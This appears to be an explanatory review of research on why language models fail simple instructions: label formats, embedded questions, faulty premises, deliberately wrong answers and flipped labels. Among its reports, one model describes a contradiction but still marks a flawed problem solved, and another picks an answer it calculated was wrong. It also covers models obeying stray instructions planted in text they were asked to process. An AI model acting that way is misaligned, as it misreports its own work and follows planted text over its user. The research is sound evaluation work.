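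Every model, including those left out of the table, scores at least as high as the product, whereas interference would push scores below it. But the comparison favors the models, because the wrong-option instructions are often easier. When a question has only two options, for example, removing the right one leaves a single option and nothing to sort. These figures therefore show no sign of interference but can't rule it out. They do show that models often fail at an operation for which the answer is irrelevant.

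*StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on similar operations applied to text supplied in the prompt. Its 1,511 tasks included taking every fourth character of a string and finding where a pair of letters first occurs. GPT-4o got 45% right when given the bare instruction and 49% when told to work step by step. Many of these tasks are harder than KCIF's, since they combine several operations and use random characters or scrambled codes, but people working by hand got about 95% of the random and coded strings right. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to the way language models receive text, in chunks called tokens. These are often several letters long, and a model doesn't directly see the letters inside them.

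Simple incompetence could also explain many of the failures on other operations. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025), GPT-4o-mini reasoned in writing and then deleted characters from supplied words correctly 88% of the time, but inserted them correctly only 46% of the time, and it did worse on longer words. Incompetence alone would explain the same model's score on KCIF's text-changing instructions if it performed the operation correctly about 47% of the time. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to reverse supplied words when the result was an unlikely sentence. Newer models still make such errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested three of them on reversing supplied lists, and one did markedly better than the other two. The paper attributes these errors to noise that builds up in the attention mechanism, which determines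 how much each part of the text influences the next word.

These studies make it plausible that the operation accounts for most of the loss in KCIF, but none of them used KCIF's own answers. An easy and decisive comparison would be to give the model every answer in the benchmark as text and ask it to apply every instruction, such as reversing "1250". Without those results, the multiplication baseline still relies on an approximate value for one of its two factors, though the other is well measured.

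Some of KCIF's published errors are hard to explain by the difficulty of the operation. Llama-3.1-8B had to print "Samantha" with "Date" attached, but printed only "Samantha". Gemma-2-9B had to print the answer to a question in capitals. It chose the wrong option, "clock", and wrote that it would capitalise the text, but its final output was "clock" in lowercase. Writing a common five-letter word in capitals is easy for a model of that size. These outputs look more like a habit of giving the plain answer, which fits the first proposed cause. However, they are single cases that Murthy and colleagues picked to illustrate types of error.

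Gemma's output also bears on the idea that models fail because they can't write the answer down before working on it. If that were the main problem, written reasoning should have prevented most of the failures in KCIF, where every prompt instructed the models to reason first. However, the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, and some produced reasoning without reaching a final answer. A model may also write down the answer but not the intermediate steps of the operation. In the string tests by Wang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 4 points, while letting it answer with a program raised it by 17. Further training on string tasks helped the smaller models even more. If a model performs an operation badly even with written steps, it lacks a skill that factual knowledge can't supply.

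### Labels, text and the form of the answer

The simplest change in KCIF is to ask for the text of the correct option instead of its label, which should require only copying and no additional knowledge. Murthy and colleagues report an average drop of about 20%. Across the models in their main table, the average loss is 8 or 9 percentage points, so the 20% is presumably relative to the original score. The loss ranges from 1 point for Qwen2.5-32B to 20 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Part of it comes from models that ignored the instruction and kept printing labels. Another part comes from exact matching, because PIQA's options can be long sentences and a single altered comma makes the output wrong.

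Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, made an even smaller change, keeping the options the same but labelling them A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. They told the model to pick the correct option and respond with only its letter, number or Roman numeral. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options, and on MMLU-Pro. Unlike in KCIF, the models had to answer immediately. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals.

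Most of this gap concerns the form of the answer rather than its content. On MMLU-Pro, 99% of outputs were valid labels when the options had numbers, but only 51% were valid when they had letters and 44% when they had Roman numerals. Llama-3.1-70B gave a valid letter for only 32% of the questions. When it did, it was right about 79% of the time, compared with 53% when the labels were numbers. It may have given letters mainly on easier questions, but there is no sign that letters made it forget the answers. (The MMLU-Pro accuracies contain at least one error. They credit Llama-3.3-70B with 53% correct answers in Roman numerals, when only 16.5% of its outputs were valid labels.)

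Many of the invalid outputs were numbers. Three small Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid letter for 6 to 15% of questions, but gave either a letter or a number for at least 90%. They seem to have answered "2" where the prompt called for "B". The counts cover only the form of the output, so we can't tell whether the "2" stood for the right option. If it usually did, this would be a clear case of a model knowing the answer but failing to follow a trivial instruction about it. The multiplication baseline wouldn't explain the failure, because these models can clearly print a letter.

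The size of the effect depends heavily on the test conditions, though, so Phi-3-medium's score of 0% on MMLU with letter labels is weak evidence of what it can do in general. It scored 64% when the labels were numbers. In KCIF, where the options also had letters, a version of the same model printed the correct label 72% of the time, but it could reason first and the scoring was less strict about stray characters. Lim and Lim accepted only the bare symbol, so "B." or "B. Kidney" would presumably count as a failure. They also compressed the models to save memory, which may have made them less reliable, and ran the largest ones on only 5% of the questions.

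In one experiment, Lim and Lim removed the text of the options and left only the labels, so that no model could work out the right answer. A model that followed the instruction and picked a label at random would be right 10% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The average accuracy was 10.2% with numbers, 4.9% with letters and 5.2% with Roman numerals. If the valid choices were random, about half the outputs with letters were valid, which is close to the 51% when the options had text. Models therefore failed to print a letter about as often when they had no way to know the answer. Lim and Lim count declining to choose as a failure, although pointing out that the options are blank might be more helpful.

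Removing the instruction lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 2 points with numbers, 6 with letters (too inconsistent across models to be statistically significant) and 11 with Roman numerals. An instruction about the answer can evidently help a model as well as hinder it. The result also shows that a bare question is not a neutral measure of knowledge when the scoring requires a particular format, because a model that knows the answer but replies with a full sentence can score zero. Any comparison of questions with and without the instruction has to allow for this, or it will count better formatting as greater knowledge.

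Adding three worked examples to the prompt produced no statistically significant average improvement across the 20 models, but some models improved a lot. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs that were valid letters rose from 15% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 16% to 71%. Both models could already answer with a valid letter, but the instruction alone was usually not enough to make them do so. The examples made little difference for the small Qwen models and Phi-3.

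The 2026 version of the study also compares five of the models with their pretrained originals. Lim and Lim conclude from this that the preference for certain labels begins in pretraining and that instruction tuning does not reliably remove it. Tuning raised average accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only 5. With so few models and changes in both directions, this is weak evidence for any general claim about where the preference comes from. Larger models don't always have smaller gaps. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst label styles was about 1 point for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and 72 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

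### Instructions that should change nothing

Some of KCIF's instructions don't apply to the question they come with. One PIQA question is about how to prepare windows for winter, and the instruction is to add one to the answer if it is a number. The answer is a sentence about weather stripping, so the correct output is that sentence, unchanged. If a model does worse here than when told just to print the answer text, the operation can't be the reason, because there is none to perform.

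Llama models lost 5 to 10% of their score on most of these irrelevant instructions, frontier models such as GPT-4o lost 10 to 15%, and Phi and Qwen models lost 20 to 30%. The smaller losses are not much larger than the 2 to 7% that models can lose on maths problems from rewording alone. The larger ones are harder to attribute to rewording, though the model still has to check whether the instruction's condition applies.

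Murthy and colleagues report much larger losses, 55 to 75% for most models and 35% for frontier models, when models were told to reverse a numerical answer and print it in alternating case. They class this among the instructions with no effect, but only the alternating case has no effect on a number, and reversing 1250 still changes it to 0521. They acknowledge in a note that the instruction partly applies, and these losses shouldn't be used as evidence that irrelevant instructions distract models.

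Qi and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models, in a way that does give a conditional failure rate. They first collected problems that a model had solved, covering maths, coding and questions that combine several facts. They then turned features of the model's own correct answer into instructions. If the solution used a system of equations, for example, the new prompt told the model to use one. Each problem received five such instructions, on method, length, style, structure and keywords. The model had already produced an answer that met all of them, so in principle it could succeed by repeating that answer.

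Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, still solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved without the added instruction. It kept 96.7% in maths, 92.6% in coding and 85.0% on questions that combine facts, a conditional failure rate of 15% on those questions. Other models lost far more. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, kept 94.3% in maths but only 50.8% in coding.

The losses in maths are smaller after adjusting for the effect of rewording. The six models that were also tested on reworded problems kept 87 to 91% of their solutions with the five instructions, 3 to 8 points less than with rewording alone. Claude's loss of 3.3 points in maths is within the range that rewording alone caused in those six models. Qi and colleagues ran this control only on maths, so it is unclear how much of the larger losses elsewhere would remain after the same adjustment. Scoring also contributes to the maths losses,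 since many of the failed outputs contained a correct solution in a format that the scoring program did not accept.

The instructions may also have required something new of the models. A model that happens to write a 137-word solution has not shown that it can write exactly 137 words on purpose. When the prompt sets a target, the model has to plan for it while solving the problem. Telling the models to put the correct solution ahead of the other requirements did not reliably help.

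In another test, eight models had to solve maths problems while including up to 16 required keywords. They met the keyword requirements more than 94% of the time on average, but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved without this requirement. They usually followed the instruction but sometimes got the answer wrong, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer, "Samantha", but left out "Date".

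## Questions embedded in a larger task

In KCIF, the user always wants the model to work on the question. But a question can also be part of a text that the user wants translated or proofread, and then the model should leave it unanswered. Models often answer it anyway. They also answer questions that have no valid answer, such as a sum with impossible numbers, although they can usually spot the problem when asked to look for it.

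### Answering a question instead of translating it

*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIM-Bench, a benchmark that tests how models handle such texts. Its 2,000 prompts ask a model to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that is itself a question or a request, with 100 prompts for each combination of the four tasks and five kinds of text. When GPT-4o was told to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function, it wrote the function. When it was told to make a passage about a neighbourhood rummage sale more conversational, it replied only "A. The old-timer", its answer to the multiple-choice question at the end of the passage.

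Every prompt labelled the instruction "Instruction:" and the text "Input:". GPT-4o then judged each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions. For a maths problem translated into French, it checked whether the output was in French, was still a maths problem, and added nothing to the original. An output had to pass every check, but none of them assessed the quality of the translation.

| Text to process | Llama-3.1-70B, translation | GPT-4o, translation | GPT-3.5, translation | Six models, all four instructions |
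|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 92% | 96% | 87% | 74% |
| Request for code | 82% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| Science question with options | 70% | 72% | 40% | 49% |
| Question testing for social bias, with options | 44% | 26% | 8% | 21% |
| Story summary ending in a question | 9% | 7% | 41% | 5% |

Llama-3.1-70B can translate, since it succeeded on 92% of the maths problems. It succeeded on only 9% of the story summaries in the main results, and on 0% in a later comparison that seems to use the same prompts. Hwang and colleagues don't explain why the two summary scores differ, but each comes from a single run with some randomness. They checked the failures on summaries by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. The output lengths support this, because most outputs had fewer than 200 tokens while the summaries had several hundred.

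Length explains part of the difficulty. The summaries for translation averaged 744 tokens, while the other kinds of text averaged fewer than 70. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 28% of the time with summaries of about 362 tokens and 5% of the time with summaries of about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31% to 2%. But models did much worse on the bias questions than on the science questions, although both were about the same length. Like the summaries, the bias questions describe a situation and then ask about it, and models may have learned to answer text arranged this way.

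Hwang and colleagues tried three changes to Llama-3.1-70B's translation prompt. One added the instruction "do not solve it; handle it as text" for any question or instruction in the text, but the model still translated only 13% of the summaries. Putting the instruction after the text reduced the model's success with requests for code from 82% to 8%, perhaps because a prompt that begins by requesting a program and ends with "Convert into Chinese" looks like two requests in a row. Asking for step-by-step thinking made almost no difference, but this was a weak test of reasoning because the prompt's sample output put the answer before the explanation.

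Some of the failures could be reasonable guesses about what the user wanted. People often paste a passage followed by a question because they want an answer, and someone who adds "Convert into Chinese" might want the answer in Chinese. The system prompt for every model also included "Output concisely without any separate explanation", which favours a one-line answer over a long translation. But it would be strange to read a request to proofread as a request for an answer, and both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B failed to proofread any of the 100 summaries. Llama also failed 87% of the time even with the explicit warning, which left little doubt about what the user wanted.

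The models may have understood the instruction, but a tendency to answer questions could have outweighed it. DIM-Bench lacks a control in which models translate the same summaries without the final question, so some failures may come from difficulty with long texts. The Llama models also used a setting that discourages repetition, which could make proofreading harder because it requires copying most of the text.

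Larger or newer models are not always better at this. GPT-3.5 translated far more of the summaries than GPT-4o. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer trend in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, where they put three stray instructions, such as a note to output JSON, into texts that models had to process. A model passed only if it did the user's task and ignored all three stray instructions. Without written reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) had an average pass rate of 66%, compared with 38% for the largest (235 billion).

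Following a note is sometimes defensible here too. The prompt used to generate the texts specified notes that people would "subconsciously want to follow". If a user asks a model to polish a draft, an editor's comment about its tone may well reflect what the user wants.

Su and colleagues also measured how the probabilities a model assigns to good and bad responses change with its size. They divided the perplexity of the bad responses, which followed the notes, by that of correct responses. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters, so the gap between bad and correct responses was smaller for the larger model. However, all the bad responses came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and larger models in the same family may assign them higher probability simply because the writing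 resembles their own.

Training can reduce this tendency. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 similar examples, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed 66% of the tests in which the instruction and text came in one message, up from 54%. Its scores on two general tests of instruction following also rose slightly.

### Recognising a flaw only when asked

The model answers a question it should have left alone in DIM-Bench, and one it should have challenged in FaultyScience, a benchmark that Ahn and colleagues built from questions with hidden faults. About 100 students supplied the questions, whose faults include contradictions, false statements and missing information. Two annotators independently judged each of the 1,000 test questions to be unsolvable or badly posed.

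The models received each question with three different prompts. The first just asked for an answer. The second added a hint telling the model to say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked directly whether the question had such a problem, and why.

| Model | Just answer | Answer, with a hint | Check for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
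| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

If we take these figures at face value, Qwen has a conditional failure rate of at least 88.6%. It reported a fault in 95.0% of the questions when asked to check, and it could also have passed with the ordinary prompt on at most 10.8% of all the questions.

One question is about several combined decks of cards that start with 543 clubs. Jake has 561 clubs from the deck and returns 111, and the model has to say how many clubs are then in the deck. GPT-4 answered 93, which comes from this sum:

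543 − 561 + 111 = 93

The first step, 543 − 561, gives −18, so Jake would have taken 18 more clubs than there were. Adding 111 makes the total positive, so the final answer looks sensible. When asked to check the question, GPT-4 identified that Jake had more clubs than the total available. Its response also included the objection that a standard deck has only 13 clubs, which is irrelevant when there are many decks. The question may still be answerable, because 543 could be the number left after Jake took 561, which would make the answer 543 + 111 = 654.

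### Flagging sound questions as well

FaultyScience contains no sound questions, so a model that reported a problem every time would get a perfect score on the check. The published explanations identify some real faults, but Qwen's 95.0% doesn't show how well it can tell faulty questions from sound ones.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) included this control, with 120 questions based on false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B disputed none of the false premises. When told to challenge premises, it disputed 74% of them, but it also disputed 57% of the sound questions, in one case claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Without the sound questions, the 74% would have looked like knowledge the model had failed to use. Qwen2.5-72B is much larger and may raise far fewer false alarms, but the FaultyScience results don't show whether it does. Similarly,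 in *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models on flawed questions about images, models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms.

The scoring in FaultyScience also widens the gap between the prompts. With the ordinary prompt, a response passed only if it pointed out the fault and did not then give a substantive answer based on corrected premises. A response that explained that quenching and tempering are different processes and then answered the rest of the question would fail, although many users would want that kind of response. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of false premises about images, treats correcting the premise and answering the question as compatible.

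One of the listed errors is especially hard to see as a mistake. The question was how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill over ten years, at 50 litres a day. The question didn't give the size of a pool, so the model said it was assuming about 200,000 litres and correctly calculated 0.9125 pools.

However, some recent models still notice a flaw and carry on. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses pairs of problems, with a flaw in one version of each. In one flawed problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and a gauge reading contradicts the calculation that one end lifts off. GPT-6 Astra responded that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 described the contradiction but still marked the problem as solved. Two smaller Anthropic models also returned solutions to the flawed problem, but their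 responses do not show that they had recognised the flaw. Sonnet 5 claimed that the gauge confirmed contact with the bed, and Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

### Why models answer anyway

Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to the model writing one token at a time without first choosing a task. They compared 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 found a fault in a question when asked about it but ignored the fault when answering the question. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible, as with the cards. In about 25%, it answered only the part of the question that made sense, and in about 12% it gave a helpful-sounding reply to an incoherent question. These patterns are consistent with a missing decision step, but also with a habit of answering.

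Writing one token at a time can't be the whole explanation, because models that all work this way differ widely in how often they fail. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model running on users' devices invented answers to 69% of questions with false premises, while a comparable Llama model did so for about 13%. The on-device model rarely made the opposite error, refusing only 0.7% of answerable questions.

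Models also make some checks without being asked. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem gives no price for the items Jones is selling. When the question mentioned only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not work out the total. When the question supplied an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and gave $42. It seems to have checked whether it had enough information, but not whether the information was supported. Using the price was not clearly wrong, though, because it followed the words "Given that", which can mean "assume that". The card question would also pass a check for enough information, because it supplies all the numbers for the sum.

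Models often fail to act on a flaw they have identified, so a decision to check is not the only missing step. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect, Llama 3.3 70B detected 91.2% of the traps, but in 49.5% of all cases it named the flaw and then gave an answer that ignored it. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests requests for recommendations, found that models noted a false premise in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer in 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%).

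Other failures come from a lack of knowledge. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time, partly because it could not find the correct fact to replace the false one.

### Training a model to check first

Ahn and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-72B to begin its response with a marker for either checking or answering. For each training question, they recorded one response to the ordinary prompt and one to a request to check for a fault. They then trained Qwen to produce both responses to the question alone, each after its own marker. The version that worked better used responses from Qwen itself, a method called self-distillation.

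Training normally averages the error over every token, so a single marker before a 200-token response would have very little influence. Ahn and colleagues gave the marker its own term:

loss for one response = loss on the marker + average loss on the other tokens

loss for one question = loss for the checking response + 0.6 × loss for the ordinary answer

With the ordinary prompt, the self-distilled model reached 67.8%, while the version trained on GPT-4's responses reached only 42.7%. Self-distillation hardly affected accuracy on two sets of sound questions. It fell from 42.8% to 41.7% on questions about causation and from 34.2% to 33.9% on difficult science questions.

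But the training examples don't teach the model which questions need checking. All the questions come from the faulty set, and each one appears with both markers. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the loss on the marker is lowest when the model chooses to check with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%

whatever the question is. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a greater general tendency to check, without any better judgement about when checking is necessary.

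The only detailed results on sound questions are for the version trained on GPT-4's responses. It chose the checking marker for 54% of the faulty questions, 32% of the sound causation questions and 20% of the sound science questions. It therefore distinguished faulty questions from sound ones to some extent, but it may have done so by format, since about 90% of FaultyScience's questions are open-ended and the other two sets are multiple-choice. It gave a verdict instead of an answer to about 13% of the causation questions and none of the science questions. The same breakdown for the self-distilled model would show whether its larger improvement came with more unnecessary checks.

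### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model may also state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose words that didn't rhyme when asked to write in it. It then identified the mistake when asked about its output. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this pattern after Potemkin villages, facades built to give a false impression. They argue that exams designed for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

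Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the reported failure rate was 55% for deciding whether an example fitted the concept, 40% for writing an example and 40% for editing one. The models got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an example fitted wrong. The researchers doubled this error rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would count as total failure.

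A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling of failure rates, though it also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the study had not doubled. It also objects to the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, since students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. According to the post, people would probably still do better than the models, but the study didn't test people on these tasks. It only gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept supposedly would not make. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

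Many of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to construct a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of outcomes in which no player could gain without another losing. GPT-4o failed 78% of the game theory writing tasks but only 18% of the psychology tasks. Each rate is based on about ten responses, but the difference suggests that the extra requirements caused many of the failures.

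The yes-or-no questions avoid that problem, but some of their answers are open to dispute. For psychology, the models had to identify biases in 40 Reddit posts, and the majority vote of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these wrong, compared with 9% in game theory. Researchers could test whether models fail to use definitions they know by repeating the questions with the correct definition in the prompt. If the errors remained, the models would be failing to apply the definition, rather than failing to recall it at the right moment.

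Mancoridis and colleagues have better evidence from a test that doesn't depend on experts' labels. They asked models to write examples that fit a concept and, equally often, examples that didn't. Later, in a separate conversation, they asked the same models whether each example fit the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 32% of the time. Some of these contradictions could come from a model that understood the concept but failed to deliberately write an example that didn't fit.

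## Instructions to give a wrong or unusual answer

Asking a model for a wrong answer makes it easier to tell why it fails. A model that prints "Canberra" when told to write its answer backwards ("arrebnaC") may just be bad at reversing words, but avoiding the right option in a multiple-choice question takes no such skill. Ignorance can't explain many of the failures either. A model choosing at random among four options would pick the right one 25% of the time, so a model that picks it much more often, despite being told not to, must know it.

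Farajidizaji and Raina told the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, to choose an incorrect option on reading-comprehension questions that it could answer. It still chose the correct option 95.7% of the time.

It is harder to show that habit caused the failure than to show that the model knew the answer. The habit of answering correctly may have outweighed the instruction, as in the log-odds example, or the model may have treated the prompt as an ordinary question from the start. Both would produce the same output. Honesty training may also keep a model from stating a falsehood. Some tests also require a second skill because they add a further demand, such as getting exactly half the answers wrong.

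### Negated prompts and inverse scaling

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested models on 300 items from each of nine datasets, using two prompts for each item. For school science questions, one prompt began "Generate the correct answer to the following question" and the other replaced "correct" with "incorrect". With the second prompt, any wrong option counted as a success. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better with the ordinary prompts and worse with the negated ones, while the average of the two scores stayed near 50%.

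A model that ignores the word "incorrect" will always produce that average. If it chooses the same option both times, it succeeds with exactly one of the two prompts, so a model that is right 80% of the time normally will score 20% on the negated version:

(80% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 50%

Random guessing also gives 50%, so the average alone doesn't show whether the models knew the answers. Their scores on negated prompts fell as their ordinary scores rose, which is evidence that they did.

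GPT-3's failure is not very surprising because it had no instruction tuning, but InstructGPT had been instruction-tuned and also got worse with size. Fine-tuning smaller models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on ordinary ones, leaving the average at about 50%. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to give wrong answers to both kinds of prompt. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the items averaged about 31 points more than the best model.

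Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets with this pattern, collected through a public contest, and proposes four causes. One is that models tend to repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt. For example, a model might complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" even when the user asked for a different ending. The other three are imitation of bad patterns in the training data, an easier task within the real one, and examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

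The contest task "hindsight neglect", which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, has misleading examples. The model must say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Suppose a game carries a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and somebody plays and wins. The expected result is

0.1 × $10 − 0.9 × $100 = −$89

so the right answer is "no". In the prompt's examples, however, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, and a model that copies the pattern will answer "yes". This is weaker evidence of habit than Jang and colleagues' results, because the model may have picked up the wrong rule from the examples and not be overriding an answer it knows.

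Some of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline.

Larger models clearly did better in Farajidizaji and Raina's tests. The smallest Qwen3.5 model failed 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the 27-billion-parameter version, and on a set of science questions the rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5%. The models had to choose a letter immediately, so the larger ones avoided the right answer without written reasoning. The arithmetic results were less consistent. The 27-billion-parameter model could solve 97% of one set of problems, but when told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. *Code over Words* (2026) also reports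 that larger models do worse than smaller ones when the rules in a prompt conflict with the usual meanings of words. Size is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle an unusual instruction, at least across different tasks and model families.

### Flipped labels

Another way to set an instruction against a habit is to change what the answers are called. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, used nine datasets in which a model sorts texts into two classes, and varied the labels. For film reviews, the labels included these:

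| Kind of label | Output for a positive review | Output for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Flipped | negative | positive |

The neutral labels provide a control that most tests of wrong answers lack. With "foo" and "bar", as with flipped labels, the model has to apply a mapping from the prompt, but it has no habit to overcome. GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones, so it could apply such a mapping. But when Li and colleagues flipped the natural labels, its average score fell to about chance.

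GPT-4 lost only 5 points on film reviews, but it lost 99 on SICK, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. ChatGPT lost 96 on SICK. A drop of 99 points leaves a score of at most 1%, whereas guessing would get about half the pairs right, so GPT-4 must have judged almost every pair correctly and then printed the ordinary label. This is some of the best evidence that a model can know an answer and still fail to follow a simple instruction about it, although each score is based on only 100 examples.

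It is less clear why the two tasks came out so differently. Li and colleagues suggest that the swap is harder when comparing sentences because that task requires more reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did help a great deal on the sentence-comparison datasets. It helped much less with film reviews, and GPT-4's overall average with flipped labels remained 24 points below its score with natural labels.

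The choice of flipped label mattered too. The largest model in each family did best when "0" stood for positive and "1" for negative, worse with "no" and "yes", and worst with the swapped names. The habit explanation predicts this order, because the mapping is equally simple in all three cases but the swapped names probably have the strongest ties to their usual meanings.

### How Inverse IFEval turns conventions into tests

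*Inverse IFEval* covers a wider range of habits. Researchers at three universities and Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, listed conventions that annotators follow when they write training responses, then devised instructions that require a model to break them. Specialists wrote the first questions, language models generated many more, and people checked the results. The set has 1,012 questions in 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

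| Convention | Example of an instruction that breaks it | o3-high | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has a valid answer | A multiplication problem whose four options are all wrong | 56.67 | 51.85 |
| Text contains no mistakes | Write three sentences with one, two and three typos | 88.37 | 44.96 |
| Code has comments | Write a database command without comments | 82.93 | 82.93 |
| Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten fitness tips without either | 68.35 | 44.78 |
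| Answers are correct | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 78.85 | 30.82 |
| Familiar problems need familiar methods | Two runners finish a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far did each run? | 70.56 | 51.95 |
| Instructions stay the same | Ignore several withdrawn questions and answer the last one | 84.57 | 56.17 |
| Answers agree with the facts | Name a novel's author from a passage that has it wrong | 82.10 | 64.20 |
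| **All English questions** | | **75.66** | **50.33** |

Language models scored the responses. The researchers compared candidate judges with human experts and chose the best judge and prompt for each type of instruction, which raised agreement with the experts from 88% to 98%. The 98% is probably a little too high if they measured it on the same responses they used to choose the judges. The choice of judge matters because models that grade responses can have the same tendencies as models that write them, and some reward models score an accurate answer higher even when the user requested an inaccurate one.

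Some items require little knowledge. In the example with the runners, both cover 400 metres, and their speeds are irrelevant. In a similar item, the prompt gives a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, adds details about drag and acceleration, and then asks for the weight. Claude 4 Opus worked through the physics and answered about 91 kilograms.

In another case, Claude 4 Opus found the right answer and then gave a different one. In the problem, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water, so the empty cup weighs 75 grams. The answer options were 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude calculated 75, noted that the problem might be faulty, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value".

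### Deliberately wrong answers

The models differ most when instructed to give a wrong answer. In English, o3-mini scored 93.91, Claude 4 Opus with thinking 90.32, and GPT-4.1 only 30.82. Each score covers only 93 questions, but a gap of about 60 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Still, a model can get a low score even if it is able to give wrong answers. In the published example, the model must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. It fails with ten correct answers, but also with six or none. One disputed answer can also make the count wrong. The example asks for the largest organ of the human body by surface area, and although "skin" is the usual answer, the inner surface of the lungs is far larger.

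A comparison within the benchmark suggests that models don't favor the true answer in every setting. GPT-4.1 scored 64.20 when it had to answer from a passage that contradicted the facts, about twice its score for deliberately wrong answers. In the published example, the passage says that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model only has to repeat this. Repeating a passage's claim may be easier than inventing a false answer, and it involves no counting.

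The researchers call the general problem "cognitive inertia", but the scores don't look like the result of one underlying trait. Claude 4 Opus was among the best at giving wrong answers but scored only 47.47 on unconventional formatting. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32.62 on wrong answers and 71.72 on formatting.

Repeated attempts raised scores considerably. The researchers let five models answer each question 32 times and kept the best response, and four of the five then scored close to 90 or above. They conclude that the instructions are within the models' reach. That seems right for most items, but 32 attempts make for an easy test. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass at least once with a probability of

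1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

Judging errors also add up across responses to the same question. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of passing each bad response, a model that gave only bad responses would still pass about 48% of the questions.

### Thinking and ordinary instruction following

Models that think before answering usually did better on Inverse IFEval. The largest Qwen3 model comes in a Thinking version and an Instruct version, which answers directly:

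| Qwen3-235B | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, English | 54.22 | 40.28 |
| All questions, Chinese | 70.62 | 43.28 |
| Deliberately wrong answers, English | 58.42 | 21.86 |
| Deliberately wrong answers, Chinese | 94.62 | 20.43 |
| Faulty questions, English | 5.93 | 34.81 |
| Faulty questions, Chinese | 17.04 | 45.19 |

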